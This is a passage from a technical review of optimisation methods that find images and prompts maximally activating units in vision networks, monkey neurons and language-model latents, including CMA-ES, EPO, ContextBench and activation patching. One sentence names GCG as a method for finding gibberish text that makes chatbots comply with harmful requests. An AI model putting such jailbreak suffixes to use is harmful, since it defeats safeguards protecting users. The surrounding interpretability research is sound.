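Evolved images significantly outperformed the best ImageNet photograph in 26 of the 28 layers, all but the early layers of two Inception networks. An experimenter who showed a unit more than a million photographs and took its strongest response as its maximum would therefore usually underestimate that maximum.

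The final activation depended little on the starting point, with a standard deviation of less than 10 percent across ten random starts. The final images shared colours and shapes but differed in detail. In CaffeNet's later layers, averaging the codes of two final images produced an image that activated the unit less than either of them did. A unit may therefore have several separate peaks of similar height, in which case the search gives a repeatable estimate of strength but no single best image.

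The search can give repeatable results without reaching a unit's maximum activation. When Xiao and Kreiman started from a unit's 20 best photographs instead of random codes, the final activation rose slightly in the higher layers, so random starts had evidently not reached the maximum there. Starting from middling or poor photographs made little difference.

The choice of generator mattered more for some units than for others. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), an earlier version of the work, compared a search over raw pixels with searches using eight generators, each of which reconstructs pictures from a different layer of CaffeNet. Generators based on the middle and later layers did about equally well. Raw pixels worked poorly for most targets but as well as the generators for units in an early layer, which respond to simpler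 patterns.

To imitate a living neuron, Xiao and Kreiman replaced each activation with a random spike count that averaged about 20 for a good image. The search still beat random photographs in four of the five layers they tested, but not in CaffeNet's output layer. Even when a good image produced only five spikes, the search found images that activated about half the units outside that layer more strongly than any photograph did.

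Noise also changed which search method was best. Without noise, a method that estimates the slope from small changes to the code beat the genetic algorithm in the later layers. With noise, it did worse in every layer and often failed to find a good image, because small changes to the code produce small changes in the response, which noise easily hides.

### Twelve methods and 3,000 images

A run of 10,000 images is too long for many recordings. Wang and Ponce allowed only 3,000 when they compared twelve black-box methods on units from AlexNet and from a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes meant to fool it. They tested five layers of each network at three noise levels. CMA-ES scored 0.70, a simplified version of it scored 0.68, and no other method scored above 0.36.

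The scores in this first round included the noise. In the earliest ResNet layer, selection bias made CMA-ES appear to improve from 0.48 without noise to 0.81 at the highest noise level, although noise makes a search harder. In a second round, Wang and Ponce recorded the noise-free activation of every image, and scores fell as noise increased.

The second round compared CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm from the monkey experiments on 70 AlexNet units. On average, CMA-ES reached 96 percent higher activation without noise, 52 percent higher with low noise and 46 percent higher with high noise.

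Wang and Ponce then compared a faster version of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm in 14 experiments on two monkeys, interleaving the images from both searches. They dropped two experiments in which neither method raised firing. In the other 12, CMA-ES ended with firing 44 percent higher on average, close to the result for noisy artificial units.

This is good evidence for using CMA-ES in a short experiment, but weaker evidence that the genetic algorithm would do worse in a longer one. In Xiao and Kreiman's goldfish run, the genetic algorithm kept improving until about the 6,000th image, twice as many images as this comparison allowed. Wang and Ponce also tuned the faster version of CMA-ES but ran the genetic algorithm with its published settings.

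### One update of CMA-ES

CMA-ES uses a normal distribution to describe where good codes are likely to be, instead of breeding from a set of good codes. The distribution has a mean m, a step size σ that sets its overall width, and a covariance matrix C that sets its shape. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives the equations. Each generation has five steps.

1. **Sample.** The algorithm draws new codes around the mean, x = m + σ · N(0, C), where N(0, C) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C.
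2. **Rank.** The experimenter measures the response to each code's image, and the algorithm sorts the codes by score. Only their order matters from here on.
3. **Move the mean.** The new mean is a weighted average of the best codes, with the largest weight on the top one.
4. **Reshape the covariance.** The algorithm stretches the distribution along directions in which the best codes lay far from the old mean, and narrows it along the others.
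5. **Adjust the step size.** If recent moves of the mean point the same way, σ grows. If they cancel each other out, σ shrinks.

An invented example with codes of only two numbers shows the arithmetic. The mean starts at (0, 0), with σ = 1 and equal spread in both directions.

| Code | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.3) | 9 | 2/3 |
| (0.6, −0.9) | 6 | 1/3 |
| (−0.5, 0.8) | 3 | 0 |
| (−1.1, −0.4) | 1 | 0 |

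The new mean is 2/3 · (1.2, 0.3) + 1/3 · (0.6, −0.9) = (1.0, −0.1). It would be the same if the top score were 900, so one extreme response can't move the mean further than a top-ranked response normally would.

To update the covariance, the algorithm squares the winners' distances from the old mean and averages them with the same weights. This gives 1.08 for the first number and 0.33 for the second. If the new estimate counts for 20 percent and the old variance of 1 for 80 percent, the variances become 1.02 and 0.87. The next generation will spread slightly more widely along the first number, where the winners lay further from the old mean.

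The full method adds a second term to the covariance. According to *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014), this term comes from the evolution path, a running record of how the mean has moved over several generations. A similar path controls the step size. *A parallel implementation of the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (2018) explains that the algorithm compares this path's length with the length that random selection would produce, and takes larger steps if the path is longer.

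### Why CMA-ES did better

Covariance adaptation, for which CMA-ES is named, contributed almost nothing here. A covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million independent entries, and 3,000 responses can't determine them, so the standard settings make the matrix's learning rate tiny. Wang and Ponce found that in ordinary CMA-ES, the widest direction of the final distribution had only 0.3 percent more variance than the narrowest, so the search had in effect sampled equally in all directions throughout.

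They attribute its success largely to the way its steps shrink in angle. In this generator, a code's length mostly sets the image's contrast and its direction sets the content. As the search goes on, the mean moves away from zero and the codes get longer, so a step of the same size turns them through a smaller angle. The average angle between codes in one generation fell from 90 to 29 degrees, while σ fell only from 3.0 to 2.3. The search therefore began with very different images and ended with small variations on one. *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, a summary of the project, describes this as automatic tuning of the step size.

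Wang and Ponce tested the explanation by building a method that drops the covariance update, holds the code's length fixed and shrinks the angle on a set schedule. It clearly beat ordinary CMA-ES without noise and roughly matched it with noise, so the search does not need covariance adaptation. The shrinking angle may not account for the whole gain, because the new method also starts at high contrast, which most units prefer, and Wang and Ponce had tuned its schedule.

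The result also depends on the generator. In BigGAN, lengthening a code changes the image's content as well as its contrast, and Wang and Ponce advise against fixing the code's length for that generator.

### Optimised images as explanations

Researchers often use an optimised image to explain what a unit does, a practice called feature visualisation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that these images can be badly misleading. They replaced a unit that recognises feathers with one that responds to feathers in photographs but to donuts in optimised images. The replacement uses a small added classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart, which it does correctly 99.5 percent of the time.

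Feature visualisation of this unit produces a donut, although the unit ignores donuts in photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues rewired the whole output layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With another method, they made all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

The optimised donut activates the unit, so a search would measure its influence correctly. But the unit's response to this image doesn't show how it responds to ordinary images.

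People don't plant such circuits in brains and would rarely plant them in networks, so a result from an unaltered network, Inception-V1, is more worrying. Geirhos and colleagues compared each layer's activity for a class's optimised image with its activity for photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the network, an optimised image of a cat produced activity about as different from that of cat photographs as photographs of other things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. An image can therefore strongly activate the final unit through a route that photographs rarely activate.

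They also proved that extremes alone guarantee very little about the responses in between, even if an experimenter knows the highest and lowest responses exactly and the images that produce them. The best guaranteed prediction for any other image is the midpoint, with a possible error of half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

In the toy example with one adjustable intensity, a perfect search finds an effect of +10 at one setting and −10 at another. Another source could have the same extremes at the same settings but an effect near −9 almost everywhere else. Assuming that the response is a neural network, or that it always rises as the input rises, does not improve the guarantee.

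The proof covers the worst case, and real units may be more predictable. Karantzas and colleagues found that a V4 neuron's two extreme images helped predict its digital twin's responses to other scenes, though only roughly, which partly answers the objection.

The sanity check on Inception-V1 used a standard gradient method. Images from a generator might follow more natural routes through a network, and an experimenter can test this by running the same check on them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to suggest hypotheses and then also looking at real photographs. That seems right for images evolved using brain responses as well.

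### Searching over descriptions

In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) searched over written descriptions instead of image codes. Their method needs only the probability a classifier assigns to each class, which is often all that a company offering a classifier online reveals. It works on one class at a time, starting from the description "a picture of a random object".

1. An image generator turns the description into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the target class.
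2. A program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and with a threshold of 1 percent. It then picks a stock sentence, such as one stating that confidence has improved but is still very low.
3. A language model reads the sentence, the description and a record of the best earlier attempts, and suggests changes.
4. A second language model rewrites the description in at most 20 words.

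Whenever the probability passes 1 percent, the program tests each meaningful word of the description with a separate picture. It then uses the five best words to describe the class. A run stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the classifier picks the target class for ten pictures in a row. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full run takes more than four hours.

UNBOX is a black-box search but not a genetic algorithm, since it revises one description at a time and language models choose the changes. The models can make sensible changes, such as from snow to a sled, that random mutation would take a long time to find. They help much less when the classifier relies on evidence that is hard to put into words. For example, UNBOX did poorly on the howler monkey class, where the classifier seems to rely on textures in dense foliage.

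Carnemolla and colleagues tested 30 ImageNet classes on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, which has a very different design. They compared UNBOX with two methods that use internal activations and a set of images (WWW and CLIPDissect) and one that uses the network's weights but no images (DEXTER). Higher scores in the table mean a closer match.

| Words compared with | Network | UNBOX | WWW | CLIPDissect | DEXTER |
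|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | ResNet-50 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Class name | Transformer | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Captions of training images | ResNet-50 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Captions of training images | Transformer | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Validation photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Validation photographs | Transformer | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

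UNBOX did best on the transformer in both comparisons with text, despite having little information. CLIPDissect was clearly better on the ResNet, and WWW matched the photographs better on both networks. The photograph test favoured WWW and CLIPDissect because they had used the same photographs to choose their words.

None of these scores directly measures whether the words accurately describe the classifier's behaviour. UNBOX found that the transformer's "space bar" class responds to scenes of typing whether or not the key is visible. If so, "typing" is a correct description, but it would score lower because it doesn't match the class name. Carnemolla and colleagues use this argument to defend their lower scores, but it also means that a low score could result from either a biased classifier or a failed search.

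A test with a known bias is more informative. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. Carnemolla and colleagues started from "a picture of a bird" and had another model describe the pictures the classifier was most confident about. The descriptions included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. They used these words to pick out training images that went against the pattern, then retrained a classifier with more weight on its worst-performing group. Accuracy on that group was 88.6 percent, compared with 62.6 percent after ordinary training and 89.9 percent when the experimenters supplied the true groups. The search found the bias without any training images, though the retraining needed them.

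### The side that nobody searched

Xiao and Kreiman, Wang and Ponce, and Carnemolla and colleagues all searched only for higher responses, so none of them measured how far an image can suppress a unit. The closest evidence comes from units with a suppressive ring, where an evolved image that leaves the ring empty suggests that something there lowers the response, but does not show by how much. Geirhos and colleagues included the minimum in their proofs, but their experiments, like the other studies, used images that maximise a response.

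The search is easy to reverse by changing the sign of the score. Hansen writes CMA-ES as a method for finding the lowest score, so finding the highest requires a minus sign in front. But many networks set negative activations to zero before passing them on, and Wang and Ponce recorded AlexNet's units after this step in every layer except the output. A search for the lowest activation of such a unit would end at zero with any of a huge number of images, as it would for a V4 neuron that is silent at rest. An experimenter with access to the network can avoid this by scoring the activation before negative values are set to zero.

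A similar floor exists when the experimenter can see only a classifier's probabilities. If an unrelated picture gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.0001, no image can lower it by more than that. The experimenter could instead start from a picture that gives goldfish a probability of 0.5 and search for additions that reduce it. But the probabilities of all classes sum to one, so adding a dog could lower goldfish's probability just by raising that of "dog", without affecting the goldfish unit. A better score is the ratio of goldfish's probability to that of a third class, such as "teapot". In a standard classifier, this ratio depends only on the difference between those two units' activations, so a change in the dog unit alone doesn't affect it.

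## Prompts evolved to activate features inside language models

UNBOX searched over written descriptions, but an image generator turned each one into a picture before it reached the classifier. A language model takes text directly as its input pattern, and an experimenter with access to the model can score a prompt by the activation of any component inside it. In that case, e(x) is the text's influence on that component.

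### Why text is harder to search than images

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A search over images can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the response rises, but tokens don't allow such small changes, because no token lies a tenth of the way from "dog" to "canine". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ different 12-token prompts.

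The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can vary continuously. An experimenter could therefore use gradients to optimise the embeddings and then replace each one with the nearest real token, but the resulting prompt may activate the target only weakly, as Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024).

Even a search that handles tokens well tends to end in gibberish, because readable text makes up a tiny fraction of all token sequences and the activation score doesn't favour it. Ponce and colleagues solved a similar problem with pixels by using a generator that produces only picture-like images. Thompson and colleagues instead let the search propose any prompt but penalised improbable ones.

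The penalty is the prompt's cross-entropy. A language model gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it, and the cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the prompt. If each token had a probability of 1 in 40, the cross-entropy would be 3.7. Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, gives the same average for 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large text collection. The standard deviation is 1.1, so a prompt with a cross-entropy above about 6 is unusual text.

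### SAE latents as targets

Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that activate single artificial neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Later searches mostly target SAE latents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a language model's activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If h is the activation at one token, the strength of latent i is

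fᵢ = φ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the direction that the latent reads, bᵢ is a constant, and φ sets low values to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds h by adding up the active latents, each multiplied by a second direction dᵢ. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept, such as French text or references to celebrities.

A typical latent is at zero for almost all text, so r₀ is zero and the activation is itself e(x). Like a V4 neuron that is silent at rest, the latent has no room to show suppression, and all the searches below look only for high activations. (A direction without this floor, such as that of a probing classifier, can be searched both ways.)

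### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson and colleagues call their method Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). For a prompt t, it tries to minimise the loss

L(t) = −f(t) + λ · CE(t)

where f(t) is the activation, CE(t) is the cross-entropy, and λ is the weight on fluency. Nobody knows in advance which λ will give a readable prompt that still activates the target, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10.

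1. The algorithm starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each prompt, it computes gradients that estimate how the loss would change if any token in the vocabulary replaced the token at any position.
3. It shortlists the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Each prompt produces 32 offspring. Each offspring has one new token, which the algorithm draws at random from the shortlist for a random position.
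5. The model runs on all 256 offspring, which gives the true activation and cross-entropy of each.
6. For each of the eight values of λ, the algorithm keeps the offspring with the lowest loss. The same offspring can fill several places.
7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, the algorithm keeps only the best prompt for one randomly chosen λ and rebuilds the population from it, which helps it escape from minor peaks.

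EPO is an evolutionary algorithm, with a population, mutation and selection, but it is not a black-box search because step 2 needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Without the gradients, EPO would have to choose among about 600,000 single-token changes to each prompt. The shortlists reduce that to 6,144, of which EPO tries 32.

Four prompts from a run on one Pythia neuron show how λ affects selection.

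| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | −1.93 | 1.10 | 31.4 |
| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | −2.30 | 0.98 | 33.7 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 4.13 | −2.61 | 1.11 | 38.2 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | −3.85 | 2.76 | 68.9 |

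The strange poker prompt has the lowest loss at λ = 0.1, the second prompt at λ = 1, and the first at λ = 10. A run therefore produces a trade-off curve, a set of prompts in which higher activation comes only with less fluent text, and the experimenter chooses a point on it afterwards. Comparing neighbouring prompts also shows the effect of small changes. Replacing the stray "m" at the end of the first prompt with a full stop lowers its activation from 2.27 to −0.11.

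With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO becomes Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an earlier method for finding text, usually gibberish, that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The neuron responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It also responded strongly to odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. An experimenter would be unlikely to find such combinations in ordinary text.

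The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random starting prompts. The neuron's response has no noise, so the whole difference comes from the search getting stuck in different places. Someone who ran EPO only once could have reported less than a quarter of the highest activation found. For prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the range was wider, from 0 to 8.6.

The label "example neuron" fits only the neuron's highest activations. Activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to about 5. This is a real instance of the problem Geirhos and colleagues raised in their proofs, that extreme responses may reveal little about those in between.

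### Two variants and 205 latents

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for searches of this kind. One task is to activate 205 SAE latents from Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, two openly available language models. The researchers chose latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

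They also proposed two variants of EPO. Changing one token at a time can trap the search, because a word made of two tokens becomes nonsense if only one of them changes. Both variants therefore make larger changes at intervals:

- EPO-Assist gives the current prompts to GPT-4o, a commercial language model, every 50 rounds. GPT-4o writes new prompts in the same vein, and EPO continues from those.
- EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some others at random, every 15 rounds. A language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text then rewrites the rest.

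Graham and colleagues print a loss that adds the fluency term, λ times the average log-probability, instead of subtracting it. Minimising that loss would reward improbable text. The plus sign is presumably a misprint, because their EPO prompts were more fluent than the GCG ones.

The comparison includes only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, since very low values often mean the text repeats one word and very high values mean gibberish. The table gives the percentage of the 102 Gemma latents on which each method produced a higher activation than its rival. "Corpus text" is the most activating text that others had found by scanning a large collection.

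| Method | Beats corpus text | Beats GPT-4o alone | Beats standard EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 96 | 97 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 95 | 99 | 57 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97 | 99 | 60 |
| GCG | 69 | 82 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17 | – | 3 |

All three versions of EPO clearly beat corpus text and plain prompting, but the differences among the three are much smaller. Standard EPO won on 38 percent of latents against EPO-Assist and 37 percent against EPO-Inpainting, with the rest tied. On about 100 latents, a sign test would give p-values of roughly 0.06 and 0.03.

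Graham and colleagues also report average activations, each divided by the latent's highest activation on corpus text. EPO-Inpainting averaged 3.8 and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Corpus text should score at most 1 on this scale, but one text scored 35, so some of the reference values must be wrong. The win rates are more reliable because they compare methods within each latent, so the reference value cancels out.

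GPT-4o's poor result is weak evidence about black-box search in general. Graham and colleagues gave it the corpus examples and a published description of the latent, but did not show it the score of each attempt. GPT-4o would have done better by copying the best corpus example. A fairer black-box baseline would use the scores, as UNBOX used a classifier's probabilities.

The fluency window is also generous. A cross-entropy of 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average for 12-token pieces of the Pile, and the poker prompt in the earlier table would easily fall within the window. The comparison is rough because the benchmark used other models and often longer text. Still, part of EPO's advantage over corpus text probably comes from prompts that few people would call fluent.

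Some of the prompts corrected existing descriptions. The corpus examples for one latent mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but EPO's variants activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. The published description of another latent was misleading, and GPT-4o followed it, but the searches showed that the latent responds mainly to the number "1".

### Stories and a second meaning of "rash"

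In the other core task, the search edits one sentence of a short story to change the word that the model predicts at the end. The benchmark lists 500 stories, which appear to be 100 handwritten ones with five possible target words each. The score is the target word's logit minus the logit of the word that would naturally follow, where logits are the numbers that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. A higher score can therefore mean that the edit made the target more likely, the natural word less likely, or both.

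In one story, economic experts find a young politician's healthcare plan to be "sound", and EPO had to make the word "rash" more likely. It replaced the sentence about the politician's careful research with a meaningless string that included "shingles", "fever" and "headache". This raised the score by evoking "rash" as a skin complaint, not as a description of a hasty plan. The measured influence is real, but it doesn't show that the model had become more critical of the plan.

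Simpler shortcuts were more common. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word in eight, exploited a second meaning in one, and reversed a sentence's implication with a conjunction in one. EPO-Assist inserted the target word in two. Thompson and colleagues had prevented such insertions in a similar task by rejecting any prompt that contained a variation of the target word.

Plain prompting of GPT-4o did best. It beat EPO on 88 percent of stories and EPO-Assist on 83 percent, although it had an advantage over EPO-Assist, whose copy of GPT-4o never received the target word. The average improvements were closer, at 2.4 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for both EPO and people who tried the task by hand, and the confidence intervals overlapped. GPT-4o had 2,639 outputs inside the fluency window, compared with 374 for EPO and 67 for people. If the win rates compare each method's best output, GPT-4o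 had many more chances to win.

The contrast with the latents makes sense, because anyone who knows the language can guess which sentence will make a burglary more likely at the end of a story, but often can't guess what activates a latent. Access to the model's internals helps most in those cases.

### Do gradients and fluency help?

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) compared four searches on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma-2 2B. Besides EPO and GCG, they tested BEAST, which builds a prompt by adding likely tokens at the end and keeping the best-scoring results. It uses the model's token probabilities and the activation scores but no gradients, so it is close to a black-box search.

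ADAPT, the paper's own method, combines the two approaches. It builds starting prompts much as BEAST does, but it can also insert tokens in the middle, and it keeps the prompts in three separate groups. It then mutates them for 25 rounds. About half the rounds use gradients to choose new tokens, and the others draw tokens that the model predicts. ADAPT reserves places for each group's best prompts so that an early success in one group can't take over the population. The fluency penalty starts small and rises later.

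ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 percent of latents, EPO on 79 percent, and BEAST on 84 percent. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers, while BEAST slightly outperformed GCG in the last layers.

Cardoso and colleagues found that EPO produced lower activation than GCG on 63 percent of latents, although it had beaten GCG on 92 percent in ContextBench. The results are compatible because Graham and colleagues, in ContextBench, discarded prompts outside the fluency window, which removed most of GCG's output, while Cardoso and colleagues counted activation alone. Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG on six independent prompts and reported the best, whereas EPO's population tends to fill up with small variations on one prompt. They gave EPO 50 rounds instead of the original 300.

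They then tested how well gradients identify useful token changes by trying new tokens in prompts from earlier GCG runs and comparing the improvements with the gradient ranking. Among the tokens that GCG would shortlist, those ranked near the top improved the prompt barely more often than those ranked lower, but they produced a disproportionate share of the large improvements. The gradient is therefore useful but very noisy, because it describes the effect of a tiny change in an embedding, while replacing a token is a large change.

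In tests on 50 latents, most of them difficult, larger fluency penalties in GCG led to lower activations. Three raters also judged, on a scale from 1 to 5, how clearly prompts for 60 latents showed the relevant pattern. Adding the penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. Higher activation correlated with clearer prompts (r = 0.65), and ADAPT's prompts received the best ratings.

A strange-looking prompt can still reveal what a latent responds to. However, the raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top corpus examples while they judged the prompts, and it is much easier to recognise a known pattern in gibberish than to discover an unknown one. Fluency may therefore matter more than this test suggests for latents that nobody has described yet. One rater was also an author of the paper, though the prompts appeared in random order.

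### Searching compared with scanning a corpus

The usual way to interpret a latent is to run the model on a large corpus and collect the passages that activate it most. One scan covers every latent, while a search must be run separately for each. An EPO run took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, running it once for each of the 16,384 latents in one of Gemma's autoencoders would take about 38 days. Searching makes more sense for a handful of latents, or for directions that no earlier scan has covered.

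Searching also finds higher activations than scanning existing text, but the advantage depends on how natural the prompt must be. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens on 50 random directions in each of seven layers of the residual stream, the running total of activity that each layer reads from and adds to. EPO found higher activations when they accepted any prompt, but the scan did slightly better when they required EPO's prompts to have a cross-entropy below 6. They did not apply this limit to the corpus text, which may have helped the scan a little. EPO beat the scan at an ordinary level of fluency for the "example" neuron, so random directions may be an unfavourable case.

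A newer method avoids repeating the search for every direction. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text that activates it. After some initial training on examples, they used reinforcement learning to make the copy write higher-scoring texts, with scores based on the original model's activations. EPO took 280 times as much computing time per direction as the trained copy took to write 64 texts, not counting the training.

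On 512 latents not seen in training, the best of eight texts from the trained writer activated 89 percent and exceeded the peak activation from a corpus of 10 million tokens on 31 percent. That 31 percent is far below EPO's 96 percent in ContextBench, but the writer produces natural text and optimises the angle between the activation and the direction, not the size of the activation. The models, latents and corpora also differ.

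The generated texts activated latents strongly but were less useful than corpus passages for describing them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent, either from the generated texts or from corpus passages. A judge then used the description to pick out new corpus passages that activate the latent. The judge identified 38 percent of these passages using descriptions based on generated texts, compared with 71 percent using descriptions based on the corpus. The generated texts were too similar to one another, so the descriptions were accurate but narrow. Choosing a more varied set of generated texts did not close the gap.

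The test passages came from a corpus, which favours corpus-based descriptions, but that is the right test if the aim is to describe what a latent responds to in ordinary text. Scanning a corpus seems better for that aim, while evolutionary search seems better for finding rare triggers and the upper end of the latent's activation range.

### Many inputs for one activation

Instead of looking for the text that activates a direction most, an experimenter can collect many texts that produce nearly the same activation and see what they have in common. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, start from a sentence x̂ and its activation ẑ at one place in the model. They then sample other sentences x with probability

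P(x) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ) / ε)

where z(x) is the activation that x produces, d is the distance between the two activations, k is a function that falls as the distance grows, and ε sets the size of the neighbourhood. If the sentences near "John is a doctor" are about Mary and Alice but always about doctors, the activation probably carries the profession and not the name.

The researchers measure this with the feature consistency rate, the probability that a sampled sentence shares a given property with the original. In an invented example, the original sentence is about a doctor named John. If nine of ten sampled sentences are about doctors and two are about John, the rate is 0.9 for the profession and 0.2 for the name. The rate must be compared with a baseline, because if nine in ten sentences in the whole task were about doctors, 0.9 would be no higher than chance.

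Random sentences almost never produce activations close to the target, so Luo and colleagues trained a generator to propose better ones. They trained it on pairs of sentences and activations, adding noise to each activation so that the generator wouldn't just reproduce the original sentence. They compared it on GPT-2 small with the generator from an earlier method, *InversionView* (2024). Averaged over the model's 144 attention heads (components that carry information from one token position to another), the new generator reduced the share of proposals that fell outside the target's neighbourhood from 10.2 to 3.5 percent. For the worst head, the share fell from 60.5 to 31.7 percent.

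These experiments used sentences from narrow tasks, often built from templates, so the samples can't reveal a property that never varies within the task. A later version of *InverseScope*, at the ICML 2026 conference, extends the method to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike those in training.

Sampling answers a different question from EPO. It describes what a typical activation carries and leaves the limits of the response unexplored.

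### What activates a latent and what the latent does

None of these methods measures a latent's effect on the rest of the model. Even when a prompt strongly activates a latent, the latent may raise the probability of a related word, lower it, or have almost no effect.

Reversing the sign of every later weight that reads from the latent would completely change the latent's effect on the output, but EPO would still find the same prompts with the same activations, provided that a separate model measured their fluency. The search depends on the autoencoder's wᵢ, the direction that the latent reads, and not on dᵢ, the direction that it contributes.

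In Luo and colleagues' results, sampling inputs could not distinguish attention heads that promote the right answer from heads that suppress it. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". The five heads that carried the right name most consistently included some that earlier researchers had found to promote that name in the output and others that they had found to suppress it.

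The texts that activate a direction are often still a good clue to what it does. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 119 steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Other researchers had designed the training method for these vectors around their effect on output. The trained writer produced texts that activate each vector, and a language model used them to pick the matching behaviour from ten candidates, correctly 84 percent of the time. But this test mainly measures whether the texts reveal the vector's topic. A text about gambling might fit either a vector that encourages gambling or one that discourages it.

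To measure a latent's effect, an experimenter has to change the latent while keeping the prompt fixed, which is a form of activation patching. A prompt from EPO is convenient for this because it activates the latent strongly, so setting the latent to zero removes a large contribution. The resulting change gives the sign and strength of the latent's influence on the output for that prompt. If the prompt is nearly gibberish, the experimenter should repeat the measurement on ordinary text that also activates the latent.

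## Attention heads that help on some prompts and hurt on others

Activation patching measures a component's effect on one prompt, but the same component may have a weaker or opposite effect on another. Attention heads are the best-studied examples. Averaging over a fixed set of prompts can hide this variation, much as testing with a single laser pulse failed to reveal most of the effects the mouse auditory cortex can have on the midbrain.

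### How activation patching works

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Other papers call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs.

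1. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. The experimenter runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. All later components recompute their outputs from the changed input, so the result includes the changes in their outputs too.

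The experimenter also needs an output measure, m(x), such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The signed effect of component c on prompt x is then

s(c, x) = m(x) − m(x with c replaced)

This is e(x) again, with the replaced run as the control. A positive value means the component raises the measure on this prompt. Some papers reverse the subtraction. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), for example, a positive change means the component is unnecessary for a reading of the idiom or even inhibits it.

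### The choice of replacement

The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over a reference set, or its activation on another prompt (resampling). The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists these options along with random values. Different replacements can give different results.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, so they used average activations instead. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average activation always being there. Their prompts were two-name sentences like Luo and colleagues'. In one, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". They took the averages from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which removed the information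 about which name was repeated and kept the grammar.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. If a component's activations on the two prompts have the midpoint a₀, replacing its own activation a with the value v gives the dose

λ = (v − a₀) / (a − a₀)

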